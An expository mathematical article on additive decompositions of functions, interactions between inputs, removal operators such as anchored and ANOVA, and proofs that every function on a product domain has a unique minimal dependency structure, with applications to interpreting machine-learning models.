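# The minimal dependency structure of a function and minimal additive decompositions

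## How a model can be written as a sum of terms, and what an interaction is

An additive decomposition writes a function of several inputs as a sum of simpler functions, each of which uses only some of the inputs. For example, x1 + x2·x3 is the sum of a term that uses x1 and a term that uses x2 and x3. There are infinitely many other ways to split the same function, and many of them combine inputs unnecessarily. The minimal dependency structure of a function is the collection of input groups that must appear together in some term of every such sum. For x1 + x2·x3 the groups are {x1} and {x2, x3}, and every function has exactly one such collection. A decomposition is minimal if it never combines a group of inputs in one term when another decomposition of the same function avoids doing so.

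Statisticians have long worked with sums of this kind. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, trace the best-known version, functional analysis of variance (functional ANOVA), back to work by Hoeffding in 1948. *GRANITE* (2026), a paper on where different explanation methods agree, notes growing interest in the idea among people who interpret machine-learning models. The idea carries over easily to a trained model because the model, whatever happens inside it, is a function that takes in numbers and returns a prediction.

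### A model as a sum of terms

We write f for the model and x1, …, xd for its inputs. The theory assumes a product domain, meaning that each input has its own range of values and f returns an output for every combination of those values. A model that estimates blood pressure from height and weight meets this condition because it returns an estimate even for combinations no person has, such as a height of two metres and a weight of twenty kilos. The assumption matters because if x1 and x2 always had to be equal, x1·x2 and x1² would be the same function, and there would be no definite answer to whether it combines two inputs or uses only one.

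An additive decomposition of f has the form

f(x) = Σ f_S(x_S), with one term for every subset S of {1, …, d},

where x_S stands for the values of the inputs in S, and f_S depends on nothing else. The term for the empty set is a constant. A term on a single input is a main effect, and a term on two or more inputs is an interaction term. Any of them may be zero, which is just as well, since d inputs have 2^d subsets. Ten inputs already give 1,024 terms: the constant, 10 main effects, 45 terms on pairs, 120 on triples and 848 on larger sets.

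Such a decomposition always exists. Gevaert and Saeys (2024) prove this in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* with the trivial decomposition, which puts all of f into the term that uses every input and sets the other terms to zero. This satisfies the definition but doesn't help anyone understand f.

Asking for a decomposition with more terms does not help either. Molnar's textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* gives a deliberately silly example. For any function f of three inputs, it sets the constant to 0.12, the main effect of x1 to 2·x1 plus the number of shoes the reader owns, and the other main effects and all the pair terms to zero. It then defines the three-way term as f minus all the other terms, so the terms add up to f for any f and any number of shoes.

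The same thing can happen less visibly. Take f = x1 + x2·x3, which Gevaert and Saeys use as their running example. It also equals

2·x1 + (x2·x3 − x1).

Both sums equal f exactly, but the rewritten one has a non-zero term that depends on all three inputs. Someone who saw only the terms might wrongly conclude that x1, x2 and x3 act jointly on the output. A non-zero interaction term alone therefore doesn't show that f has that interaction, because the term may come from how someone chose to split f up.

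### What an interaction is

A definition of interaction that depends only on f therefore has to consider every way of writing f as a sum. Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008) give the standard definition in *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*. Two inputs xi and xj interact if f cannot be written as the sum of a function that does not use xi and a function that does not use xj.

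*Function Trees* (Friedman, 2024) starts from a more intuitive version of the definition, in which xi and xj interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. In x1 + x2·x3, raising x2 from 0 to 1 adds x3 to the output, so x2 and x3 interact. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds 1 whatever the values of x2 and x3, so x1 interacts with neither.

It takes only a line of algebra to see that the two versions agree. Hold all the other inputs still and pick any reference values bi and bj. If the effect of moving xi away from bi does not depend on xj, then

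f(xi, xj) − f(bi, xj) = f(xi, bj) − f(bi, bj),

and so

f(xi, xj) = f(xi, bj) + f(bi, xj) − f(bi, bj).

On the right-hand side, f(xi, bj) does not use xj, and the remaining two pieces do not use xi, which is exactly the kind of sum that the definition asks for. Conversely, if f is such a sum, a change in xi affects only the function that leaves out xj, so the size of the effect can't depend on xj. (This is one place where the product domain matters: the argument needs f to have a value at mixed points such as (xi, bj).)

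For a smooth function f, interactions can also be found by differentiation. The inputs xi and xj interact if the derivative of f with respect to xi and then xj is non-zero somewhere. *SAILS* (2026), a paper on analysing interactions with surrogate models, states this criterion and a second one, that two inputs interact exactly when some functional ANOVA term containing both is non-zero. The second criterion depends on using the functional ANOVA decomposition. It fails for the decomposition 2·x1 + (x2·x3 − x1), where the non-zero term in brackets contains both x1 and x2 although they do not interact.

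Similarly, a group of three or more inputs interacts jointly if f is not a sum of functions that each leave out at least one member of the group. Sorokina and colleagues give two examples. The function x1·x2 + x2·x3 + x1·x3 has an interaction between every pair of inputs but no three-way interaction, since each product leaves one input out. The function x1 raised to the power x2 + x3 does have a three-way interaction. A three-way interaction also requires an interaction within each pair. If x1 and x2 don't interact, for example, then f is the sum of a function without x1 and a function without x2. Each of these leaves out a member of {x1, x2, x3}, so the three inputs don't interact jointly.

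By this definition, x1 + x2·x3 has one interaction, between x2 and x3, no matter how many terms we use to write it. The term x2·x3 − x1 contains all three inputs but has no three-way interaction. Friedman, like Gevaert and Saeys, calls x1 additive because f is a function of x1 alone plus a function of the other inputs. An irrelevant variable is a more extreme case, an input whose value never changes the output.

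It is easy to mix up interaction with correlation, and Sorokina and colleagues add a footnote to warn against it. Correlation is a property of the data, and interaction is a property of the function. Height and weight go together in almost any population, but a model that adds three times the height to twice the weight has no interaction between them. (Correlation can still cause trouble when someone tries to measure interactions, which is a different matter.)

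Knowing which interactions a model needs helps people explain it. Friedman points out that people can plot the effect of an additive input by itself, and the plot is right whatever values the other inputs take, whereas they have to study interacting inputs together. If they leave out an interaction that matters, the plots are misleading, because the shape of each curve changes with inputs that the plot does not show. An interaction can also be a discovery. In data on bird abundance, Sorokina and colleagues found a strong interaction between time and location. A fatal eye disease was spreading slowly out of the northeastern United States, so the yearly change in bird numbers depended on the region. If the interaction had come only from the choice of decomposition, they would have looked for a cause that didn't exist.

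### Building a decomposition by removing inputs

The terms of x1 + x2·x3 can be read directly from the formula. Most trained models have no formula short enough for that, so a usable method has to work from the model's outputs alone. Even a short formula can leave the decomposition unclear. Molnar's chapter considers x1·x2 with both inputs positive. The formula seems to consist of an interaction and no main effects, but raising x1 raises the output whatever the value of x2, so it would be odd to say that x1 has no effect of its own. A decomposition therefore needs a rule for how much of the product to attribute to x1 alone.

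Removal operators supply such a rule. A removal operator P_T takes a function and returns one that no longer depends on the inputs in T. Removing nothing leaves the function as it was. Write F_S for what remains of f after the removal of every input outside S, so that F_S uses only the inputs in S. The term for S is then F_S minus everything that smaller sets already explain:

f_S = F_S − Σ f_T, summed over all subsets T of S other than S itself.

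The formula is recursive. It starts with the constant F_∅ for the empty set, then gives the main effects, then the pairs, and so on. For example, we can remove inputs from x1 + x2·x3 by fixing them at the baseline values x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and x3 = 1.

| Inputs kept (S) | What remains of f (F_S) | Term (f_S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| x1 | x1 + 1 | x1 |
| x2 | x2 | x2 − 1 |
| x3 | x3 | x3 − 1 |
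| x1, x2 | x1 + x2 | 0 |
| x1, x3 | x1 + x3 | 0 |
| x2, x3 | x2·x3 | (x2 − 1)·(x3 − 1) |
| x1, x2, x3 | x1 + x2·x3 | 0 |

The terms add up to f, and the only remaining interaction term is the one on x2 and x3. The recipe moved part of the product x2·x3 into main effects for x2 and x3, and the amount depends on the baseline. With a baseline of zero for every input, the only terms would have been x1 and x2·x3.

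Substituting the smaller terms into the recursion, one level at a time, gives a formula with no recursion in it:

f_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · F_T, summed over all subsets T of S, including S itself,

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. This is the inclusion-exclusion formula, and Gevaert and Saeys call the result the canonical additive decomposition. For the pair x2 and x3 it reads F_23 − F_2 − F_3 + F_∅, which in the table is x2·x3 − x2 − x3 + 1, or (x2 − 1)·(x3 − 1) again. It is also the algebra from the two-input argument above in another guise: move everything in that last equation to one side, and the condition for no interaction is that an alternating sum of four values is zero. Fumagalli and colleagues observe that both formulas are cases of Möbius inversion, a general result about sums over subsets. In practice the alternating form lets someone compute a single term without first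 computing the smaller ones, although a term on k inputs still needs 2^k different versions of f.

The terms always add up to f, because the recursion defines the last term, on all d inputs, as f minus the rest. Gevaert and Saeys also prove the converse, that every additive decomposition comes from this recursion with some choice of removal operator. Start from any decomposition and define F_S as the sum of all its terms on subsets of S. That sum uses only inputs in S, so it counts as a removal, and the recursion gives back the original terms. For 2·x1 + (x2·x3 − x1), the corresponding operator turns x1 + x2·x3 into 2·x1 when it removes x2 and x3. The definition permits this, although it is a strange result for a function in which x1 appears once.

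Whether the recipe creates needless terms therefore depends on how the operator removes inputs. In *On decompositions of multivariate functions*, Kuo, Sloan and colleagues (2010) build their operators from one projection per input. They prove that a family of these operators, including two of the standard choices below, never creates an interaction term that is unnecessary for representing f.

### Four ways to remove an input

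Most decompositions in use rely on one of four removal rules, which differ in what they put in place of the missing inputs. The right-hand column below shows the result of applying each rule to x1 + x2·x3 with only x1 kept. Capital letters stand for inputs drawn at random from the data, E for an average, and b2 and b3 for baseline values.

| Decomposition | What happens to the removed inputs | x1 + x2·x3 with only x1 kept |
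|---|---|---|
| Anchored | They stay fixed at a baseline point. | x1 + b2·b3 |
| ANOVA | The rule averages them out one at a time, as if all inputs were independent. | x1 + E[X2]·E[X3] |
| Marginal | The rule averages over their joint distribution and ignores the values of the kept inputs. | x1 + E[X2·X3] |
| Conditional | The rule averages over their distribution among cases that share the values of the kept inputs. | x1 + E[X2·X3 given X1 = x1] |

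In this example, the ANOVA and marginal results differ by a constant, the covariance of x2 and x3. The conditional result can differ by more than a constant. If x2·x3 tends to be large when x1 is large, the average in the last row rises with x1, so what remains of f after the removal contains an effect of x1 that is not in the formula for f.

When the inputs are statistically independent, the ANOVA, marginal and conditional rules all give the same answer. Fumagalli and colleagues show that for a linear function, the marginal rule also matches the anchored rule if the baseline is the average of the data. All four rules give different answers only when the inputs are correlated and the function is non-linear.

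Each rule has drawbacks. The anchored rule needs the fewest queries, one model query for each F_S, but its terms depend on a baseline that someone has to choose. The marginal rule uses the data instead, but each average takes many queries. Both can query the model at combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a height of two metres with a weight of twenty kilos, and a model fitted to real people may return almost anything there. Conditional averaging stays with realistic combinations, but it needs the distribution of the missing inputs for each setting of the kept ones, which has to be estimated from data. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) notes that the marginal rule retains minimality but the conditional rule does not, since with correlated inputs it can produce interaction terms for a function that has no interactions.

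## Proof that every function has one minimal dependency structure

The removal rules above can give different terms for the same function, and some rules create interactions that others avoid. We can call those interactions needless only if there is a definite set of interactions that the function requires. Gevaert and Saeys prove that there is one for every function on a product domain, since all decompositions that can't be simplified further combine the same groups of inputs. Their proof needs no calculus or probability.

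### Dependency structures and how to compare them

A dependency structure of f is a collection of input groups such that f is a sum of terms, one for each group, and no group lies inside another. The second condition makes the collection an antichain.

For x1 + x2·x3, the groups {x1} and {x2, x3} form a dependency structure. The groups {x1} and {x1, x2, x3} do not, because {x1} lies inside the larger group, even though the function can be written as 2·x1 + (x2·x3 − x1). The term 2·x1 is also a function of all three inputs that ignores x2 and x3, so we can add it to the larger group's term and drop {x1}. The same merging works for any decomposition. We list the groups with non-zero terms, delete every group that lies inside another, and add its term to the term of a remaining group that contains it.

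On three inputs, x1 + x2·x3 has exactly five dependency structures.

| Dependency structure | A sum that uses these groups |
|---|---|
| {x1}, {x2, x3} | x1 + x2·x3 |
| {x1, x2}, {x2, x3} | (x1 + x2) + (x2·x3 − x2) |
| {x1, x3}, {x2, x3} | (x1 + x3) + (x2·x3 − x3) |
| {x1, x2}, {x1, x3}, {x2, x3} | (x1/2 + x2) + (x1/2 + x3) + (x2·x3 − x2 − x3) |
| {x1, x2, x3} | x1 + x2·x3 as a single term |

One structure lies below another if each of its groups is contained in some group of the other. The structure in the first row lies below all the rest, and every structure lies below the one in the last row. Neither of the structures in the second and third rows lies below the other, because {x1, x2} is not contained in {x1, x3} or {x2, x3}, and {x1, x3} is not contained in either group of the second row. A dependency structure is minimal if no other dependency structure of the same function lies below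 it.

The ordering requires the antichain condition. Without it, two different collections could each lie below the other, as would happen with the collection {x1}, {x1, x2, x3} and the collection containing only {x1, x2, x3}. A lowest collection would then not be unique.

A function's minimal dependency structure can have more groups than its other dependency structures, because the ordering depends on whether the groups of one structure fit inside groups of another. For example, the function x1·x2 + x2·x3 + x1·x3 has a dependency structure with one group, {x1, x2, x3}, and another with three groups, the pairs {x1, x2}, {x2, x3} and {x1, x3}. The three pairs are the minimal structure, because each pair fits inside the triple and the triple fits inside none of the pairs.

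With a suitable formula, we can read off the minimal structure even when there are many inputs. Sorokina and colleagues test their method on a function of ten inputs that the statistician Giles Hooker had used in 2004:

π^(x1·x2)·√(2·x3) − arcsin(x4) + log(x3 + x5) − (x9/x10)·√(x7/x8) − x2·x7.

Its minimal dependency structure is {x1, x2, x3}, {x4}, {x3, x5}, {x7, x8, x9, x10}, {x2, x7}. Groups may overlap, so x3 and x7 each belong to two of them, and x6 is absent because the function does not use it. A formula can appear to have interactions that the function lacks. For example, both terms of (x1 + x2)² − 2·x1·x2 combine x1 and x2, but the expression equals x1² + x2², so its minimal structure is {x1}, {x2}.

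### Hooker's ANOVA structure

Gevaert and Saeys present the dependency structure as a generalisation of the "ANOVA structure", which Hooker introduced in 2004 for one particular decomposition, functional ANOVA. When the inputs are independent, the variances of the ANOVA terms add up to the variance of the whole function, so each term has a definite share of it. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) describes one of Hooker's methods as a search for the smallest set of terms whose variances reach a share chosen in advance. With many inputs, the search can stop at a given group size, with a warning that larger interactions may be present.

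*Formal Hypothesis Tests for Additive Structure in Random Forests* (2014) describes Hooker's work in terms of partial additivity. A function F of three inputs is partially additive in x1 and x2 if x1 and x2 do not interact, or equivalently if {x1, x3}, {x2, x3} is a dependency structure of F. Hooker measured how far F is from any sum of functions on those two groups, and used this distance to find the interactions needed to reproduce a chosen percentage of F's variation.

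A threshold on variance can give a different answer from the exact definition. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2021), in *Interactions and computer experiments*, consider the ratio x1/(x1 + x2). If x1 and x2 are independent and both follow a gamma distribution with mean 10 and variance 10, the two main effects account for 99.9% of the variance, so a search with a 99% target would stop at {x1}, {x2}. But the ratio is not additive. From x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, raising x1 to 2 adds 1/6 to the ratio, and raising x2 to 5 subtracts 1/3. If the ratio were additive, making both changes would lower it by 1/6, but it falls by 3/14. Its minimal dependency structure is therefore {x1, x2}.

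The more useful answer depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a good approximation can ignore an interaction that accounts for 0.1% of the variance. The exact structure has the advantage of not depending on the distribution of the inputs, whereas the 99.9% figure would change with a different distribution. Its disadvantage is that it includes every interaction, however small, even one that comes from a tiny irregularity in a trained model.

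### The proof

Every function has at least one minimal dependency structure. The trivial decomposition makes the single group of all d inputs a dependency structure of every function. We start from this structure and move to another one below it whenever one exists. This descent never returns to an earlier collection of groups, and there are only finitely many collections, so it must stop, and it can only stop at a structure with no other below it, which is minimal.

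Two descents might still stop at different places. Suppose they did, and call the two minimal structures 𝒜 and ℬ. Both give f as a sum:

f = Σ a_A, with one term for each group A in 𝒜,

f = Σ b_B, with one term for each group B in ℬ.

Some group U in ℬ is not contained in any group of 𝒜. Otherwise, every group of ℬ would be contained in a group of 𝒜, so ℬ would lie below 𝒜, and 𝒜 would not be minimal.

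Now set the two sums equal and isolate the term for U:

b_U = Σ a_A − Σ b_B, where the second sum leaves out U.

None of the groups on the right contains all of U. We chose U so that no group of 𝒜 contains it, and no other group of ℬ contains it because ℬ is an antichain.

Next, we fix every input outside U at some value. The left-hand side does not change, because b_U does not use those inputs. On the right-hand side, a term on a group V can now depend only on the inputs that V shares with U, and these are only some of the inputs in U because V does not contain all of U. So b_U is a sum of functions that each use only some of the inputs in U, which contradicts the assumption that b_U needs all of them together.

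We can replace U in ℬ with the smaller groups and merge any group that now lies inside another into the larger one. The result is still a dependency structure of f, and it lies below ℬ. It differs from ℬ because none of its groups contains U. This contradicts the minimality of ℬ, so 𝒜 and ℬ must be the same.

The central step is easier to see with numbers. Take x1 + x2·x3 again, with {x1}, {x2, x3} as 𝒜 and the second row of the table as ℬ. (This ℬ isn't minimal, so the argument should show us how to improve it.) The group {x1, x2} fits inside no group of 𝒜, and its term is x1 + x2. Isolating that term gives

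x1 + x2 = x1 + x2·x3 − (x2·x3 − x2).

If we set x3 to 5, the right-hand side becomes x1 + 5·x2 − 4·x2, which is a function of x1 plus functions of x2. So we can replace {x1, x2} with {x1} and {x2}. Since {x2} lies inside {x2, x3}, we merge the two, which leaves {x1} and {x2, x3}.

Because the minimal structure is unique, it also lies below every other dependency structure of f, since repeatedly moving from any of them to a lower one can end only there. So in any decomposition of f into a sum, each group of the minimal structure fits inside the group of some non-zero term. This does not establish which decompositions have no larger groups than these, which requires a separate argument about removal operators.

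### What the structure says about each input

A group S of inputs of f interacts jointly, in the sense defined earlier, exactly when S is a subset of some group in the minimal structure of f.

Suppose first that no group in the minimal structure contains S. Then every term in the corresponding sum leaves out at least one member of S, so by definition S does not interact jointly. Conversely, suppose that S does not interact jointly. Then f is a sum of functions that each leave out some member of S, so f has a dependency structure in which no group contains S. The minimal structure lies below that one, so none of its groups contains S either.

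It follows that an input xi is irrelevant exactly when it appears in no group of the minimal structure, a corollary that Gevaert and Saeys prove separately. If xi is in no group, f is a sum of functions that do not use xi. If f does not use xi, then the group of all the other inputs is a dependency structure by itself. Every group of the minimal structure must be a subset of that group, so none contains xi. By similar reasoning, an input is additive exactly when no group contains it together with another input.

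A three-way interaction requires all three pairwise interactions, a rule that Sorokina and colleagues credit to Hooker. The rule extends to interactions of any size. If a set of variables interacts, some group in the minimal structure contains it, and that group also contains all of its subsets, so they interact too. The converse is false, so the interacting pairs alone do not determine the minimal structure. For example, x1·x2·x3 and x1·x2 + x2·x3 + x1·x3 have the same three interacting pairs, but the minimal structure of the first is the single group {x1, x2, x3}, while that of the second consists of the three pairs.

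### Why the domain has to be a product

Only the freezing step of the proof depends on the domain. When we fix the inputs outside U, the inputs inside U must still be able to take all their values, and they can because we assume a product domain.

Without that assumption, uniqueness can fail. Suppose the domain contains only points with x1 = x2, and let f = x1. On this domain f also equals x2, so {x1} and {x2} are both dependency structures. Neither fits inside the other, and any smaller structure would have no inputs, which would make f constant, so both are minimal.

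With U = {x2}, isolating its term gives x2 = x1, and the proof breaks down when we freeze x1. Freezing it at 3 makes the right-hand side the constant 3, but it also leaves only one point in the domain, where x2 = 3, so we can no longer use the equation to learn how the left-hand side varies. The corollary about irrelevant inputs also fails. Neither input can change while the other is fixed, so both are irrelevant by the definition, yet f isn't constant.

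It matters here whether the restriction comes from the domain or from the data. Gevaert and Saeys also discuss f = x1 when the data have X2 = X1 with probability 1. Every data point then lies on the diagonal, but the function still has a value at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, and its minimal structure is {x1}. Correlated data, however extreme, leave the minimal structure of such a model unchanged, although they can affect methods that use the data to remove inputs. (With categorical inputs, some combinations may be impossible by definition, and then the domain itself may have gaps.)

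Gevaert and Saeys take all the terms from some linear space of functions, and the proof also requires that space to contain the functions that result from freezing. The usual choices, such as all functions, continuous functions or polynomials, meet this requirement. In a space that doesn't, a function can have more than one minimal structure. An artificial example is the space of all weighted sums of x1 + x2 and x3 − x2. It contains x1 + x3, which we can write either as one term on {x1, x3} or as (x1 + x2) + (x3 − x2), with terms on {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}. Neither structure lies below the other. We can't split x1 + x3 into x1 and x3, because the space contains no function of a single input except zero. Both structures are therefore minimal.

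### The structure depends on the scale of the output

Uniqueness holds for a given function, and people often have some choice about which function to study. Take exp(x1 + x2). Applying the alternating sum from the previous section, with a baseline of zero, gives

exp(x1 + x2) − exp(x1) − exp(x2) + 1 = (exp(x1) − 1)·(exp(x2) − 1).

This is non-zero whenever neither input is zero, so x1 and x2 interact and the minimal structure is {x1, x2}. The logarithm of the same output is x1 + x2, whose minimal structure is {x1}, {x2}.

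The same thing happens with classifiers. Many classifiers compute the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then convert it into a probability p. Suppose the log-odds are x1 + x2. Increasing x1 from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88 if x2 is 0, and from 0.88 to 0.98 if x2 is 2. The effect of x1 on the probability depends on x2, so the two inputs interact on the probability scale but not on the log-odds scale.

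The difference can be as large as possible. If the log-odds are a weighted sum of ten inputs, all with non-zero weights, the minimal structure on that scale has ten groups of one input each. On the probability scale it has one group with all ten inputs, because the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into probabilities has non-zero derivatives of every order. Sorokina and colleagues give a related reason for not using generalised linear models in their interaction detector: these models apply such a curve to a weighted sum, and the curve hides the additive structure. Similarly, the inputs interact in the ratio x1/(x1 + x2), but if both are positive and we treat the ratio as a probability, its log-odds are log(x1) − log(x2), which has no interaction.

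So the statement that two features interact in a classifier is incomplete unless it specifies whether the output is the probability or the log-odds. The irrelevant inputs are the same on both scales, because if changing an input never changes the probability, it never changes the log-odds either.

Statisticians have long used this freedom. *Efficient optimization of expensive black-box simulators via marginal means* (2025) traces the practice to the Box–Cox transformation of 1964, which statisticians apply to the output before fitting a model. The paper's method searches for the best settings of computationally demanding simulators, such as those used to design neutrino detectors. It models the output as nearly additive after a transformation, because a limited number of runs can be enough to estimate single-input functions, even when there are many inputs.

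### Interactions that no change of scale can remove

Transforming a function's output can remove some interactions but not others. Following Berrington de González and Cox, Borgonovo and colleagues call a function's interactions removable if some monotonic transformation of the output makes the function additive. The interaction in exp(x1 + x2) is removable. So is the one in x1·x2 if both inputs are positive, since the logarithm of the product is log(x1) + log(x2).

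If x1 and x2 can also be negative, the interaction in x1·x2 is no longer removable. Raising x2 raises the output when x1 is positive and lowers it when x1 is negative. An increasing transformation preserves both directions and a decreasing one reverses both, so the directions still differ. They cannot differ in an additive function, because raising x2 by a given step changes the output by the same amount whatever x1 is. Borgonovo and colleagues list the interaction in sin(x1 + x2), with both inputs between 0 and π, as removable, but it is not, for the same reason. Raising x2 from 0 to π/2 takes the output from 0 to 1 if x1 is 0, and from 1 to 0 if x1 is π/2. The interaction is removable on a smaller domain where x1 + x2 stays between −π/2 and π/2, since the sine only rises there.

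For smooth functions there is a more general test, which Borgonovo and colleagues take from Henry Scheffé's 1959 book on the analysis of variance. Write η for the transformation, f_i for the derivative of f with respect to xi, and f_ij for the derivative with respect to xi and then xj. If η(f) is additive, its mixed derivative is zero for every pair of inputs:

η′(f)·f_ij + η″(f)·f_i·f_j = 0.

Dividing by η′(f) gives Scheffé's condition,

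f_ij = ω(f)·f_i·f_j, with ω = −η″/η′.

ω depends only on the value of the output, and the same ω must work for every pair. For exp(x1 + x2), all the derivatives equal f, so ω(f) = 1/f. Solving for η then gives the logarithm.

The condition fails for x1 + x2·x3. The inputs x1 and x2 do not interact, so f_12 = 0. Since f_1 = 1 and f_2 = x3, ω must be zero wherever x3 is nonzero. But x2 and x3 do interact, and f_23 = 1 is impossible if ω is zero. The logarithm would remove the interaction from x2·x3 alone (for positive inputs), but no transformation can remove it once x1 is added. Taking the logarithm of x1 + x2·x3 makes matters worse by introducing a joint interaction among all three inputs.

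Borgonovo and colleagues are particularly interested in functions that follow different formulas in different parts of their domain. In their opening example, an analyst fits a regression to the output of an unknown computer model. After the analyst adds products of the inputs, the regression accounts for 89.6% of the variance and every interaction coefficient is statistically significant. But the interaction in the computer model comes from a change of formula, and the model contains no products.

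A later example in the paper shows how this works. For inputs between −1 and 1, the output is sin(x1) + sin(x2) when x1 is negative and sin(x1) + sin(2·x2) otherwise. Each formula is additive, but x1 determines which one applies, so the effect of x2 depends on x1. If both inputs start at −0.5, moving x1 alone to 0.75 adds 0.80 to the output, and moving x2 alone to 0.75 adds 1.16. Moving both to 0.75 adds 2.64, well over the 1.96 sum of the separate changes.

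They conclude that interactions due to a change of formula are never removable, and state a theorem that no monotonic transformation makes a piecewise-defined function of more than two inputs additive. As stated, the theorem is too broad. The function |x1| + x2 + x3 has one formula for negative x1 and another for positive x1, but it is already additive. Interactions can also be removable when the formula changes. For example, exp(|x1| + x2 + x3) has interactions, and taking the logarithm removes them all.

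The conclusion still holds for many piecewise functions. One of the paper's examples has four inputs between 0 and 1. The output is x1 + x2 + x3 when x4 is at most 0.5, and x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2 when x4 is larger. When x4 is at most 0.5, the output is a plain sum with values from 0 to 3, and the only monotonic transformations that keep it additive are linear over that range. A linear transformation cannot remove the x1·x2 term that appears when x4 is larger. Since the same transformation must apply to both regions, no monotonic transformation makes the whole function additive.

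The minimal structure of this function is {x3}, {x1, x2, x4}. The input x4 belongs with x1 and x2 because it switches their interaction on and off. If we only used the model with x4 below 0.5, the minimal structure would be {x1}, {x2}, {x3}, and x4 would be irrelevant. A structure computed over the whole domain may therefore include interactions that don't occur in the region of interest.

### The structure depends on the choice of inputs

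The other choice is how to describe the inputs. Changing the units of an input makes no difference, and neither does any other one-to-one change to each input separately, since a function of height in metres is also a function of height in centimetres. Mixing inputs does make a difference. Let u = x1 + x2 and v = x1 − x2. Then

x1·x2 = (u² − v²)/4.

The product needs an interaction between x1 and x2, but in terms of u and v it is additive. On the whole plane both descriptions have a product domain, so each has a unique minimal structure, {x1, x2} for one and {u}, {v} for the other. (If x1 and x2 are limited to a square, the possible values of u and v form a diamond, which isn't a product domain, and the uniqueness proof no longer applies directly.)

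A free choice of coordinates can remove the interactions from x1 + x2·x3, which a change of output scale cannot do. Replacing x1 with w = x1 + x2·x3, while keeping x2 and x3, loses no information, because x1 = w − x2·x3. The function is now w, with one relevant input and no interactions, but only because the new input is the function's output. A search for coordinates with fewer interactions must therefore restrict the coordinates allowed, for example to weighted sums of the original inputs.

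## Proof of which decompositions are minimal

Only some removal rules always avoid terms on larger groups than the minimal dependency structure requires. For a group S, the super-S terms of a decomposition are the terms whose groups contain S, including the term on S itself. A rule gives a minimal decomposition if, for every function and every S, its super-S terms are all zero whenever some decomposition of the function has all its super-S terms equal to zero.

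A minimal decomposition must avoid needless interactions for every function. The trivial decomposition does so for x1·x2·x3, but it puts x1 + x2·x3 into a single three-way term, so it isn't minimal. Someone explaining a trained model doesn't know in advance which kind of function it is, so they need a rule that works for both.

### Removing inputs one at a time

Kuo and colleagues build their decompositions from d operators, P_1 to P_d, where P_j removes x_j from a function. The operators are linear, so removing x_j from a sum gives the same result as removing it from each term and adding the results. They also commute, so the order of removal doesn't matter. Each P_j is a projection onto the functions that don't depend on x_j, which means that its output never depends on x_j and that it leaves functions that already don't depend on x_j unchanged. To remove a group of variables, we apply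 their operators one after another.

Fixing xj at a baseline value and averaging over xj with a fixed distribution are both operators of this kind. Removing x2 from x2·x3 gives m2·x3, where mj is the baseline value or average of xj. Removing both variables, in either order, gives m2·m3.

Write I for the operation that changes nothing. Then I − P_j picks out the part of a function that is lost when we remove xj. With F_S again standing for what remains of f after the removal of every input outside S, the term on S is

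f_S = Π (I − P_j) F_S, with one factor for each input j in S.

Multiplying out the brackets gives the alternating sum from the first section. For the pair x2 and x3, (I − P_2)(I − P_3) F_23 becomes F_23 − F_2 − F_3 + F_∅, because removing x3 from F_23 leaves F_2, removing x2 leaves F_3, and removing both leaves F_∅. In 2010, Kuo and colleagues described their explicit formula for the terms as new even for the ANOVA and anchored decompositions, which mathematicians had used for decades.

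The product form makes it easy to follow each part of a function through the calculation. For example, to find the term on x2 and x3 for x1 + x2·x3, we first remove x1, which leaves m1 + x2·x3. The factor I − P_2 sends the constant m1 to zero and turns x2·x3 into (x2 − m2)·x3. Applying I − P_3 then gives (x2 − m2)·(x3 − m3).

If we remove x2 from the result, we get zero. The same holds for any term and any of its own inputs, because removing xj twice has the same effect as removing it once, so P_j(I − P_j) = P_j − P_j·P_j = 0. This is the annihilating property. In an anchored decomposition, it means that a term is zero wherever one of its inputs is at the baseline. In an ANOVA decomposition, it means that a term averages to zero over each of its inputs.

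No other decomposition has this property for the same operators. Rieger and Wendland (2024) state this for the anchored case in *Constructive Approximation of High-Dimensional Functions with Small Efficient Dimension*, but the following argument holds in general. Suppose f is a sum of terms that all have the annihilating property, and we remove every input outside S. Each term that uses a removed input vanishes, and the others don't change. So F_S is the sum of the terms on subsets of S, which is the recursion that defines the decomposition.

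### The 2010 theorem

Kuo and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that every decomposition built in this way is minimal. For the proof, suppose that f is a sum of pieces h_U, where no group U contains all of S, and let R be any group that does. We want to show that f_R is zero.

By linearity, we can compute f_R by applying the product formula to each piece h_U and adding the results. Since U doesn't contain S, there is some input xk in S that h_U doesn't use. But xk belongs to R, so I − P_k is one of the factors in the formula for f_R. The operators commute, which lets us apply this factor first:

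(I − P_k) h_U = h_U − h_U = 0.

The remaining operators act on zero and return zero. This happens to every piece, so f_R = 0.

For x1 + x2·x3, let S = {x1, x2} and use the pieces x1 and x2·x3. The formulas for the three-way term and for the pair {x1, x2} both contain the factors I − P_1 and I − P_2. Since I − P_2 maps x1 to zero and I − P_1 maps x2·x3 to zero, both terms are zero for any choice of baseline or distribution.

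The step h_U − h_U = 0 requires P_k to leave h_U unchanged. This requirement is easy to overlook because operators can look like reasonable projections without meeting it. For example, setting P_j f = 0 for every f and every j gives the trivial decomposition. These operators are linear and commute, applying one twice is the same as applying it once, and their output, zero, doesn't depend on xj. But P_2 maps the function x1 to zero instead of x1, so I − P_2 doesn't eliminate x1.

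Gevaert and Saeys call removal operators separable if removing one group and then another always gives the same result as removing both at once. They cite the 2010 theorem to support the claim that every linear rule with separable operators is minimal. This is too broad as worded, because the trivial rule is linear and separable but not minimal. The claim becomes correct if we also require that removing an input doesn't change any function that doesn't use it.

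The product formula also gives a shortcut for checking one group. If we apply the factors I − P_j for the inputs in S directly to f, without first removing the other inputs, we get the sum of all the super-S terms. (Each factor leaves a term unchanged if the term's group contains xj and wipes it out otherwise.) For an anchored decomposition of three inputs and the pair x1 and x2, this sum is

f(x1, x2, x3) − f(b1, x2, x3) − f(x1, b2, x3) + f(b1, b2, x3).

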